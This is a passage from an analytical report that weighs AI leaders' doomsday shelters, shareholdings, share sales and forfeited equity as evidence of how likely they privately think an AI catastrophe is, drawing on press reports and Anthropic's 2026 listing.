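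These people give a baseline for judging those who run or invest in AI companies. For each executive or investor, it helps to ask whether the shelter would help against misaligned AI, whether the preparation began before the person worried about AI, and whether ordinary personal security explains it.

### Altman's supplies and basements

Sam Altman is the only head of a leading AI company who has described his own disaster preparations in detail. In 2016, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and OpenAI was less than a year old, he told Tad Friend of *The New Yorker* that prepping was an odd hobby of his. He said he had guns, gold, batteries, water, antibiotics, potassium iodide, Israeli army gas masks and land at Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* reprints the passage.

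He also explained why, saying that when his friends got drunk, they talked about how the world would end. He began with a synthetic virus, because a Dutch laboratory had made bird flu far more contagious some years before. The other popular scenarios were "AI that attacks us" and nations fighting with nuclear weapons over scarce resources.

So AI was on his list, and he was already concerned about it by the time of the interview. But the supplies suit the other two hazards better. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine after a nuclear explosion or reactor accident, and gas masks protect against airborne hazards. Water, batteries and remote land are useful in almost any breakdown, including one that AI caused, but none of these things would help much against a machine that was trying to kill him. If everything except the land cost $50,000 and had only a 10% chance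 of saving a life he valued at $1 billion, it would be worth buying if he put the chance of disaster at 0.05% or more.

Later articles present AI as the only reason for Altman's stockpile. The Deep Dive's headline in 2023 said that he had the guns and masks in case AI takes over. Harrison Dupré wrote in 2025 that Altman could turn to his stockpile in the event of "AI-inflicted armageddon". In November 2026 the Russian news site РБК summarised an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* about how the "princes of AI" are getting ready for the end of the world. The summary, *Техномиллиардеры Цукерберг, Альтман и Маск готовятся к возможному концу цивилизации из-за ИИ* (2026), says that Altman is stocking up on weapons, gold and medicine. Those items are from the list he gave ten years earlier, though РБК describes the stockpiling in the present tense. The three articles probably all repeat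 that one piece of evidence.

Altman gave a more useful answer in 2023, when Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* asked him on stage whether he was worried enough about AI to have a bunker. He said he had "structures" but no bunker, and then, as Business Insider reported, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. If a bunker wouldn't help, q is zero for the hazard Stern had in mind. He gave up nothing by saying this, so it doesn't prove what he believes, but the reasoning is right whoever gives it. If Altman thinks this way, his structures don't indicate whether he puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% or 50%.

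In July 2025, Sam Altman said on Theo Von's podcast (Metacast's *#599*, 2025) that he had heavy, reinforced concrete basements but nothing he would call a bunker. He mentioned war as the hazard, and Ammon News quoted him in its headline, *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'*. The United States had bombed nuclear sites in Iran a month earlier, so war was a natural concern. A reinforced basement could also protect someone so famous from an intruder.

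### Sutskever's bunker

Ilya Sutskever's is the only one of these stories in which AI is clearly the reason for the shelter. According to people who were there, he told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that going into it would be optional. The journalist Karen Hao reported this in *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with some 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Neither OpenAI nor Sutskever replied when Hetzner and Ivanova asked for comment for *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (2025). The BBC notes that it is unclear whom Sutskever meant by "we", and none of these reports describes an actual bunker.

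According to Hetzner and Ivanova, Sutskever thought that governments around the world would badly want so powerful a technology, and that the scientists who had built it would need protection. People usually repeat his line as though he expected the AI to turn on everyone, but this is a fear of spies, soldiers or missiles. In this report's terms, it is a personal danger to a small group of people who have something that states want.

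If the account is accurate, it is good evidence that in 2023 Sutskever expected AGI fairly soon and thought it would be powerful enough for states to fight over, since the plan makes no sense otherwise. It is much weaker evidence that he thought AGI would kill everyone. As Altman said, a bunker would be of little use against a hostile superintelligence, and anyone who thought AGI would be fatal on release would be unlikely to plan to release it from a bunker. One researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that building AGI would bring about a rapture, "Literally a rapture." That might suggest he expected something closer to the end of the world, although in Christian belief the rapture saves the faithful. But this is a colleague's description of his beliefs, and no one has reported that Sutskever spent money on them.

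### Zuckerberg on Kauai

The biggest and best-documented shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which develops AI. In December 2023 *Wired* reported that he was building a 1,400-acre compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai for about $270 million, with an underground shelter of more than 5,000 square feet. *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure* (Smith, 2024) repeats the main details, including what looked like a blast-resistant metal and concrete door, an escape hatch with a ladder, and separate energy and food supplies. Almost everyone on the site had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and different crews could not talk to each other. Workers who spoke anonymously guessed that it was a post-apocalyptic bunker, or even an underground city.

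A year later, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Zuckerberg whether he was building a doomsday bunker. He said no, it was a little shelter, like a basement. Business Insider quotes a fuller version of his answer, in which he said it had a lot of storage space and was "a hurricane shelter or whatever". People laughed at the word "little", since the shelter is twice the size of an ordinary house. But Kauai does get hurricanes, and Hurricane Iniki wrecked much of the island in 1992. A family would want a heavy door, a second way out, and stored food and power if a storm cut the island off for weeks or after a nuclear war, so the design doesn't show which disaster he had in mind.

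Zuckerberg reportedly started on the Kauai ranch as early as 2014, according to the BBC, but the reports do not show when he decided on the shelter. In 2017, when he already owned the ranch, he said publicly that people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI were being rather irresponsible. If the shelter is a sign that he fears AI, either he was hiding that fear in 2017 or he added the shelter later for a new reason. A simpler explanation is that he is an extremely rich man who likes privacy. He has also spent a reported $110 million on eleven properties in one Palo Alto neighbourhood, where he has apparently added 7,000 square feet underground. These spaces are listed as basements in his building permits, though some neighbours call them a bunker. In 2025, *Wired* found that he had bought another 962 acres beside the Kauai compound.

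The whole Kauai compound, of which the shelter is only a part, costs 0.135% of a $200 billion fortune, equivalent to $135 for a person with $100,000. RTÉ says that, for the owner, building the shelter is not even comparable to an ordinary person buying a small garden shed.

### Thiel in New Zealand and Argentina

Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, has the longest record of planned retreats. He became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending only twelve days there, though the normal rule required years of residence. He later applied to build a lodge set into the hills of the South Island, but the planning authorities refused because it would damage the landscape. RTÉ reports that he had told Altman of a plan to fly there in a natural disaster or political breakdown. The citizenship came four years before OpenAI existed and eleven before ChatGPT, so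 a recent scare about AI can't explain it. Thiel might have worried about AI before then, but he reportedly named only disasters and politics.

Thiel's move to Argentina in 2026 is the newest case and the one in which reporters most directly mention AI. The Washington Times (2026), summarising a *New York Times* report, says that he bought a $12 million mansion in Buenos Aires, temporarily moved his family there and enrolled his children in local schools. It describes the move as "driven by" his concerns about taxation, nuclear war and the risks of AI. The Nation describes the same report more cautiously, as suggesting that Thiel might see Argentina as a possible refuge from "runaway artificial intelligence". The difference matters because this reported motive is the only link between the move and AI.

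Taxes alone would be reason enough for many billionaires to go to Argentina, and Thiel also met President Javier Milei, whose politics are much closer to his own than those of most governments. *Why is Peter Thiel in Argentina?* (Bawa and Rothman, 2026) compares the speculation about his motives to reading tea leaves. Moving to Buenos Aires wouldn't protect anyone from a misaligned superintelligence, which could presumably reach the southern hemisphere. A friend of Thiel's thinks Argentina would be unaffected by a nuclear war in the north, a claim The Nation ridicules. But if Thiel fears unrest caused by AI, Argentina would probably be a better place than California to sit it out.

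The house is an even weaker sign than a bunker, because its owner can live in it and sell it. If Thiel could resell the mansion for $11 million, the insurance has cost him $1 million, and on the earlier assumptions the chance of disaster would need to be only 0.2% to justify that cost. If he would have bought a house in Buenos Aires anyway, the insurance cost him nothing extra.

RTÉ found no details of any bunker belonging to Elon Musk but pointed to his plan for a colony on Mars, which he presents as a way for humanity to survive a disaster on Earth. This is the only plan in the group meant to prevent human extinction. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, long before he became known for his warnings about AI. A colony would be a good precaution against an asteroid but a much poorer one against AI, because a system able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably get to Mars too.

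### Threats against the people who build AI

By 2026 the heads of AI companies had a much more immediate reason to want secure homes. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a man from Texas and, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. At a court appearance in July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing and more details emerged about the man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

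Some articles count a second attack on Altman's home. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares the attacks with the violence of the Industrial Revolution. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports a shooting near the property soon after the first attack, but OpenAI said it was unrelated. It also describes 13 shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, with a note that read "no data centers".

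Anthropic has also received threats. Five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into the company's lobby, carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it, and told a guard that the executive was going to be killed. That month another man, who had applied for a job there under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children. Ellis and colleagues report that executives at technology companies large and small are rethinking their personal security.

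These attacks can't explain anything built before them, such as Altman's basements, which existed by July 2025, or Zuckerberg's shelter, which was under construction by 2023. But kidnappers and stalkers were already reason enough to build a strong room. Since April 2026, a new wall or underground room at an AI executive's house has been almost worthless as evidence about p(doom), because even an executive who thought AI was perfectly safe would want protection from people who think it is dangerous.

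Judging by the threats, the preppers who told Osnos in 2017 that they feared "the pitchforks" were right that AI would make some people violent towards those who build it. So far, though, the attackers seem to be isolated individuals, and their violence is far from the collapse some preppers were stocking up for.

### How far the shelters show fear of AI

Preparing for survivable disasters could reflect beliefs about AI, because AI may make almost all of them more likely. It could help someone design a virus, attack a power grid or take so many jobs that politics breaks down, and governments might go to war over it. A leader who expects these things has good reason to own land, water and a generator. Even if he prepared for a pandemic or a war, AI may be why he expects one. Altman put a synthetic virus and hostile AI in the same short list, and Sutskever directly linked a bunker to AGI. Both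 know far more about the technology than the public does. When a leader talks publicly about abundance while his builders sign nondisclosure agreements, it is reasonable to wonder whether he is more worried than he lets on. Harrison Dupré points to this contrast between the utopian speeches and the private property.

This argument is better than the usual one, that billionaires are hiding from hostile AI. It supports the claim that some of these people think there is perhaps a 1% or greater chance of a breakdown they could live through. Many people who have never thought about AI would agree after a pandemic and several years of war, and the rich can act on that belief for a small fraction of their wealth.

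The case for hidden fear is harder to make. Altman wasn't hiding anything, since he told a magazine about his supplies and about AI in the same conversation, and in 2023 he signed the statement on extinction. Zuckerberg's public optimism leaves room for a secret fear, but he is said to have started on his retreat as early as 2014, and the shelter has a plausible local reason. If private fear of AI drove these projects, the most worried leaders would probably also have the most elaborate shelters. But the largest properties belong to Zuckerberg and Thiel, who made their fortunes in other businesses and began looking for land years ago. The best-known stories don't involve Amodei, despite his public estimate of 25%. He may own a shelter that nobody has found, or he may have concluded, like Altman, that it wouldn't help. The simplest explanation is that the people with bunkers are those who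 have had billions of dollars for a long time.

Better evidence would be a change in behaviour soon after leaders learned something new about AI. Suppose an executive who had never prepared for a disaster moved his family to a remote farm with its own power a few weeks after seeing the results of an internal safety test, with no war, epidemic or threat against him at the time. If several colleagues who had seen the same results did likewise, their moves would be hard to explain without a new belief about AI, though it would still be a belief about a disaster they thought they could survive on a farm.

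## Owning a stake in an AI company

Shareholdings are much better documented than private shelters, which outsiders know about mostly from anonymous workers and old interviews. A court can make an executive disclose shares, and a company has to publish its leaders' holdings before it lists on a stock exchange. Most of what the public knows about AI leaders' wealth comes from two events in 2026, a lawsuit against OpenAI and Anthropic's listing. The figures are fairly reliable, but many of these people received their shares as pay and had few chances to sell them, so the size of their holdings is weaker evidence of their choices than it may appear.

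### Who owns what

Sam Altman runs OpenAI but owns no shares in it directly. He has a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment, as Dina reports in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (2026). He also holds stakes in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. In May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine such companies. They were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion, a fusion company that has agreed to supply OpenAI with energy. Altman testified that he had recused himself on both sides of that deal.

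Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, owns far more of the company. He testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). That was about 3.5% of OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion. Brockman also owns part of Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's private wealth.

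Anthropic's seven co-founders each held roughly 1.4% of the company, or about 1.69 billion shares between them, according to the prospectus it filed on 26 October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). The prospectus named all seven as selling stockholders, meaning they planned to sell some of their own shares in the listing, but left the amounts blank.

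Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced the shares at $83 and that existing stockholders would sell 23,648,646 of them. Each founder sold exactly a seventh of that number, 3,378,378 shares, for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which cites the final prospectus. Dario Amodei sold about 1.4% of his holding and kept roughly 237 million shares, worth about $19 billion on 24 November, when the price had fallen to $81.91.

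Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees also reportedly held a combined $232 billion in shares when trading began (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though long-serving staff surely have much more than recent recruits.

Elon Musk has been promised shares on much longer terms. SpaceX, which owns his AI company xAI, gave him two awards totalling 1.3 billion shares before it listed in June 2026. One depends partly on a human colony on Mars and the other on data centres in space, and together they could be worth $650 billion or more, according to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved another enormous award, which pays out over up to ten years if the carmaker meets a series of targets. Accepting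 the Mars award doesn't show that Musk expects humanity to survive long enough to build the colony. The award costs him nothing to accept, so it is worth having even if he thinks the chance of collecting is tiny.

Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. Any shares he owns in Google's parent company, Alphabet, are a stake in a business that makes most of its money from advertising, so they would be even weaker evidence of his view of AI than Amodei's shares are of Amodei's.

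### Why "he hasn't sold" is weak evidence

AI leaders have kept nearly all their shares, as people often point out, but they could hardly have sold them for most of the time they owned them. A private company's shares have no public market, so its staff can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale to chosen investors. Brockman is still in this position. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman put OpenAI's plans to go public on hold in September 2026, saying that the company should put safety first.

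Vesting, the schedule on which shares promised to an employee become the employee's own, also delays sales. Someone who resigns early usually loses the shares that haven't vested. In 2026 Dario and Daniela Amodei each received about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Gerut reports that these pay out every quarter over several years as long as the two stay at the company. Vesting hardly matters to them, because these awards and the options they received that year together add less than 2% to what each already owns. It matters much more to a researcher who joined a year ago and whose wealth is all in unvested shares.

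Then there is the lock-up, a period after a listing during which insiders may not sell. Banks insist on one so that a flood of insiders' shares doesn't push the price down. Anthropic's founders have the longest, up to 365 days, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Other holders may sell sooner, on a schedule that Novaknown also describes:

| Date | Who may sell | How much |
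|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026, the first day of trading | Employees, consultants and some other insiders | 10% of their locked-up shares |
| From 15 December 2026 | Larger holders | 1.8% to begin with |
| After the company's results for 2026 | Employees | A further 35% |
| About mid-May 2027 | Founders | 29% |
| By 18 November 2027, or earlier after third-quarter results | Founders | The rest |

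A founder will hold almost all his shares until May 2027 whether he is terrified of AI or thinks it harmless. Until then, the fact that he hasn't sold is almost no evidence of what he believes.

The founders chose to sell some shares in the listing, but the amount is also a poor clue to their beliefs. When Anthropic first advertised the shares, it expected a price between $70 and $78. At the $74 midpoint, each founder's 3,378,378 shares would have sold for almost exactly $250 million. The seven seem to have agreed on that round sum in advance and then received more because the price rose. They presumably don't all have the same estimate of the danger, so an identical sum can't reflect each person's own p(doom).

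A frightened founder would not have needed to sell more, either. For someone who expects extinction, the main financial reason to sell is to spend the money while there is time. A founder who expected the world to end in ten years could spend $28 million a year, before tax, from this one sale. Few people would want to spend much more than that, so sales of this size fit a p(doom) of 1% about as well as one of 90%.

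### What holding shows

If a founder kept nearly all his shares after his lock-up ended and he was free to sell, that would show he expected the company to do well if things go well. Someone with $19 billion in one company could easily make himself much safer by exchanging some of it for a fund that owns thousands of companies, so he needs a fairly strong belief in the company's prospects to turn that down. But as the earlier algebra showed, the probability of extinction cancels out of the comparison, because the fund and the shares are both worthless if everyone dies.

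Buying shares is a clearer choice than keeping them. Brockman put none of his own money into his $30 billion stake in OpenAI, whereas Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director, spent about $5 million on 60,240 shares at the listing price. Liddell's purchase is better evidence of confidence in Anthropic than most insiders' much larger holdings, but it is just as uninformative about what he believes about extinction.

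People also keep shares because shares carry votes. In January 2024, Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about a quarter of the votes. A founder with that motive might keep every share even if he expected the price to fall.

Anthropic's founders can't be keeping their ordinary shares for the sake of control, because they could sell all of them and still outvote the other shareholders on most matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters and no right to profits. A company that the seven founders own together holds this share. A separate trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely, since they and the employees can together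 overrule the trust.

That arrangement shows that the founders care a great deal about who controls the company, but not why. Someone could want control because they think AI might kill everyone and want to prevent it, or simply because they enjoy power. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that power "would be closer to true" than money as his reason for doing the job, and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. None of these motives depends much on how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

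Holding shares could still be evidence of whether a leader expects an accident that ruins the company but spares most people, since anyone who expected one should want to own less of the company. If Amodei still has most of his shares at the end of 2027, that will be some evidence that he doesn't think such an accident is likely soon. The evidence will be weaker than for an ordinary shareholder, because he has promised to give away 80% of his stake and may be holding shares he plans to donate.

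### What selling shows

Employees at both companies had a chance to sell shares before any listing. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors, although the company had allowed sales of more than $10 billion. Ghaffary (2025) reports in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* that a person familiar with the deal suggested that selling less than the limit could mean staff were confident in the business.

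Anthropic arranged a similar sale in early 2026, at a price that valued the company at $350 billion. Only people who had worked there for at least a year could take part, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Investors were ready to spend as much as $6 billion, but staff sold less, and some buyers spent only a fraction of what they had set aside. SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) attributes this to optimism about the company and to the expected listing. Staff who waited gained financially, as the listing in November valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than four times the valuation in the earlier sale, although part of the increase came from new shares.

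In both cases, the staff's reluctance to sell suggests that many of them expected the price to rise. It doesn't show that they thought AI was safe, because the chance of extinction again affects holding and selling equally.

Selling shares does not show fear either, because employees have a strong reason to sell even when they expect the shares to do well. Suppose an employee has $10 million in her company's shares and nothing else. She thinks the shares are equally likely to triple or to fall to a fifth of their value, so she expects an average gain of 60%. Doubling her wealth would please her about as much as halving it would upset her. If she keeps all the shares, she ends up with $30 million or $2 million. Her best choice is to sell $6.25 million of them and keep the cash, which leaves her with $17.5 million or $7 million.

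A 50% chance that AI kills everyone before she can spend any of the money doesn't change her best choice, which is still to sell $6.25 million, because the extinction outcome is the same however she divides her money. She would make the same sale if she saw no risk of extinction, so selling most of her shares isn't evidence that she expects a catastrophe, though a reporter might well present it that way.

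What a seller does with the money would be more revealing than the sale. If she puts it into an index fund, she is probably spreading her risk. If she spends it quickly for no other obvious reason, she may expect to have little time to enjoy it. But reporters rarely learn where the money goes. The Amodeis have to report their trades to the securities regulator, but ordinary employees don't, and nobody has to report what they do with the proceeds.

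The timing of a sale could also be revealing, but US law generally forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. If an alarming safety test frightened an executive at a listed company, she could not legally sell her shares in response until the company had disclosed the result.

### Why not stop?

The cancellation result applies to someone choosing what to own. Many people who doubt AI leaders' sincerity have a simpler objection, that someone who really expected a disaster would stop causing it instead of getting rich from it. An engineer who thought a bridge had a one in four chance of collapsing wouldn't open it and collect the tolls. If she did, most people would conclude that she didn't believe her own figure. Executives who say that AI might kill everyone are also risking their own lives and their children's, so even a selfish person would seem to have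 reason to stop.

The argument from self-interest is the weakest part of this. People accept some risk of death for money. Someone who valued her life at $13 million, the figure US transport officials use, would accept an extra 1% chance of dying for $130,000. A founder who thought only of herself and stood to gain billions might knowingly accept a much larger risk.

The objection is much stronger if she cares about other people. One extra percentage point of risk that everyone dies amounts to about 80 million deaths on average. No decent person would accept that for any amount of money. If AI leaders are decent, the fact that they do this work implies that they don't think it adds anything like one percentage point to the risk.

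That still leaves open how large they think the total risk is. The usual reply to the objection, made by Amodei, is that rivals would build the technology anyway and a careful company makes it safer. On this view, a founder can sincerely believe the danger is terrible, keep working, and become rich. The bridge engineer can't make the same argument, because no competitor will open a worse bridge if she refuses to open hers.

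Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with this reply. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will take no other steps on its own to slow AI development, because it thinks such steps have to apply to the whole industry. He also concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems become able to improve their successors. Someone who believed the technology would arrive regardless might well adopt this policy, but so would someone who simply wanted to win.

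The reply may also be wrong. Every laboratory can say that the others would build the technology anyway. Each of a thousand engineers might be right that it would arrive without them, even though it would not arrive if they all left. A new competitor may make everyone hurry, so a careful company could raise the risk while its founders sincerely believe they are lowering it. This would be a serious criticism of the founders' judgement, and perhaps their morals, but not their sincerity.

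Believing the technology is inevitable may explain why a worried person works at an AI company, but not why she needs shares in it. Each of the Amodeis now has a salary of $1.4 million and could live comfortably on it. A founder might answer that refusing shares wouldn't make AI any safer, and that the money could do more good if she gave it away. Altman's experience suggests that refusing them may not win much trust either. He now regrets having no direct stake in OpenAI, and told *Vanity Fair* that it had been, "weirdly, this big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think that way about money.

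### Stakes that shape beliefs

A stake in a company can not only reflect its owner's beliefs but also change them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want to reach. If owning $19 billion of Anthropic makes Amodei more inclined to think that safe development is possible, he holds that belief sincerely, and his private view matches the one he states in public.

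Musk's lawsuit produced one piece of evidence that people around these companies worry about the influence of financial ties. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office, then worth $10 million. *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, wrote to Musk that Brockman would therefore have "greater allegiance" to Altman. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied that he didn't know that he would put it quite like that. Birchall was only guessing, and he worked for Musk, who later became Brockman's opponent. His remark also concerns loyalty, not the danger of AI.

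Researchers have better evidence from other settings. In an experiment published in 1995 by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and two colleagues, students read the same file on a road accident and guessed how much a judge had awarded the injured man. Those about to argue his side guessed considerably more than those about to argue against him, although the experimenters paid them for accuracy. The gap was much smaller among students who learned their side only after reading the file. This suggests that much of the bias enters as people take in the evidence, which would make it hard for them to notice.

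Owning something can have a similar effect. A 2007 study by Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky looked at poor families who had occupied land on the edge of Buenos Aires. Some received legal ownership of their plots and others didn't, because some of the original landowners fought the transfer in court. The two groups were otherwise very similar, but the families with legal ownership later expressed beliefs more favourable to free markets. Both studies show that interests can shift sincere beliefs, but neither involved billionaires or AI, so they don't show how far Amodei's or Brockman's beliefs have shifted.

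A large stake could push someone's p(doom) up or down. Shareholders have a reason to believe that their company is doing good and will not cause a catastrophe. They also have a reason to believe that AI will be very powerful, since that is what makes their shares valuable, and people who expect very powerful AI tend to worry about it more.

Amodei's public estimate of the risk of catastrophe still ran as high as 25% in October 2026, the figure he had given a year earlier, even though Anthropic had grown. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026), and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. The unchanged estimate is some evidence that wealth has not greatly calmed him, though he may have kept repeating a familiar number after his private view changed.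 Hubinger, who presumably owns Anthropic shares, gave his own warning only weeks before the listing, so the prospect of a fortune doesn't stop everyone from speaking out.

A better test would compare people who own different amounts of stock for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. For example, two researchers with similar views might join the same laboratory a year apart, and the earlier one might become many times richer because the share price rose in between. If surveys before and after the company went public showed the richer researchers' estimates of extinction risk moving away from those of equally experienced colleagues, the shares would be the most likely cause.

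## Giving money up: forfeited shares and pledges to donate

A researcher who gives up her shares is choosing between money and something that isn't money, such as a clear conscience or the freedom to criticise her employer. The likelier she thinks extinction is, the less the money is worth to her, so her choice depends on p. When an investor compares two assets, p cancels out because extinction would wipe out both. Giving up money should therefore tell outsiders more about someone's beliefs than holding shares does, as long as the person really gives it up.

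### What makes a signal costly

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how an act can convince people when words can't. Suppose able workers are worth $100,000 more to employers than less able ones, but employers can't tell them apart. A year of college costs an able student $25,000 in fees and effort, and a less able student $50,000 because he finds the work harder. If employers pay the extra $100,000 only to people with a three-year degree, the able student would spend $75,000 to get it and the less able one $150,000. So only the able student enrols, and employers can identify her by her degree even if college taught her nothing useful.

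Giving up money can be what economists call a costly signal. It works as a signal of fear about AI only if someone who wasn't afraid would lose more than he gained by doing the same. The loss must also be irreversible, since someone who can take the money back next year hasn't given it up yet.

Suppose two researchers each have $2 million in shares that they would lose by resigning, and each expects the publicity from a public resignation to be worth $500,000. One isn't worried about catastrophe and stays, because resigning would leave him $1.5 million worse off. The other thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone will die before she can spend the money, so the shares are worth only $1.5 million to her. She resigns if warning the public is worth at least another $1 million to her.

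Her fear lowers the cost of the sacrifice by $500,000. If she put the risk at 10%, it would lower the cost by only $200,000. Most of the difference between the two researchers has to come from how much they care about giving the warning, and someone with a strong sense of duty might care a great deal even if they put the risk at 2%. A resignation can show that a person's worry outweighed a sum of money, but we can't calculate their p(doom) from it.

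### Coxon's unvested shares

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic passes Spence's test fairly well. He left after four months, and he told Axios that employees must stay for six before their shares vest (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*), so he gave up equity when he could have waited two more months.

The date of Coxon's resignation is therefore more informative than the resignation. People who leave technology companies give up unvested shares, but a researcher who was tired of the job or had a better offer would usually stay another eight weeks to collect the first batch. If Coxon's first batch was worth $500,000, he turned down about $250,000 a month on top of his salary. According to Axios, researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably collected their shares.

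He may have had other motives, such as fame. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, and he started a round of media interviews on the day he published it (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). Forfeiting the shares made the story bigger, and fame on that scale could bring in more money than the shares were worth, through a book or a career as a commentator. But most resignation posts get little attention, and he couldn't have known that his would get more. If he thought he had a one in twenty chance of fame worth $2 million, that chance was worth $100,000 to him, which is a poor reason to give up a much larger sum.

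Burnout could explain why he wouldn't wait even two months, though it would be hard to separate from fear, because he says the danger and the pressure to race drove him out. A new employer could also have made up the loss, as technology companies often do when they recruit someone with unvested shares. But by accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, he has made himself hard to hire at two of the best-paying employers in his field.

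Coxon himself makes a slightly different argument, that he can no longer profit from talking up Anthropic. This removes a motive for lying, which helps answer people who suspect fear marketing, but it would do so equally well if he had lost the shares by accident. He also still owns OpenAI shares from his previous job, so he could profit if warnings about AI's power push up the value of AI companies, although his accusations against OpenAI in the same post make that motive seem less likely. Because he kept those shares, he gave up a smaller part of his wealth than someone whose only shares were in Anthropic.

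So Coxon very probably believes what he says, though he may not be right. Forlini praises him for giving up the shares but complains that he offered no documents, named no projects and made no proposals. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was not revealing any non-public information. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later, because companies under pressure to race skip steps. His resignation is therefore evidence of a sincere forecast by someone who had seen the work up close, but not of any particular wrongdoing.

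Sincere people are often wrong. Believers in contradictory religions have died for their faiths, and they can't all have been right. Coxon's sacrifice is also a case selected from a large workforce. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had convinced themselves on poor grounds that catastrophe was near, there would be about five such people, and one of them might well resign in public whatever the real danger. Hubinger's agreement, which Stanciuc reported, is better evidence about the danger because Anthropic put him in charge of alignment science for his expertise, although he gave up no shares to express it.

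Giving up money for a belief can also harden it. Someone who has given up a fortune because of a forecast has a strong reason not to decide later that it was wrong. Coxon's forfeit is good evidence of what he believed in September 2026, but if he repeats the same warning in 2030, the forfeit will be weaker evidence of what he believes then.

### Kokotajlo's vested shares

Daniel Kokotajlo faced a more clear-cut choice when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI's exit papers required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting at risk shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

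Burnout or another job offer can explain why someone leaves, but not why Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's terms after he had already decided to leave. All he could gain by not signing was the right to speak, and a person with nothing critical to say about OpenAI would have had little reason to refuse. There was also no obvious audience for his decision, since the public didn't yet know about the terms.

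In May 2024, soon after two prominent departures, Vox reported on the exit papers. Altman replied on X that the company had never used the clause and that he hadn't known it existed, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism.

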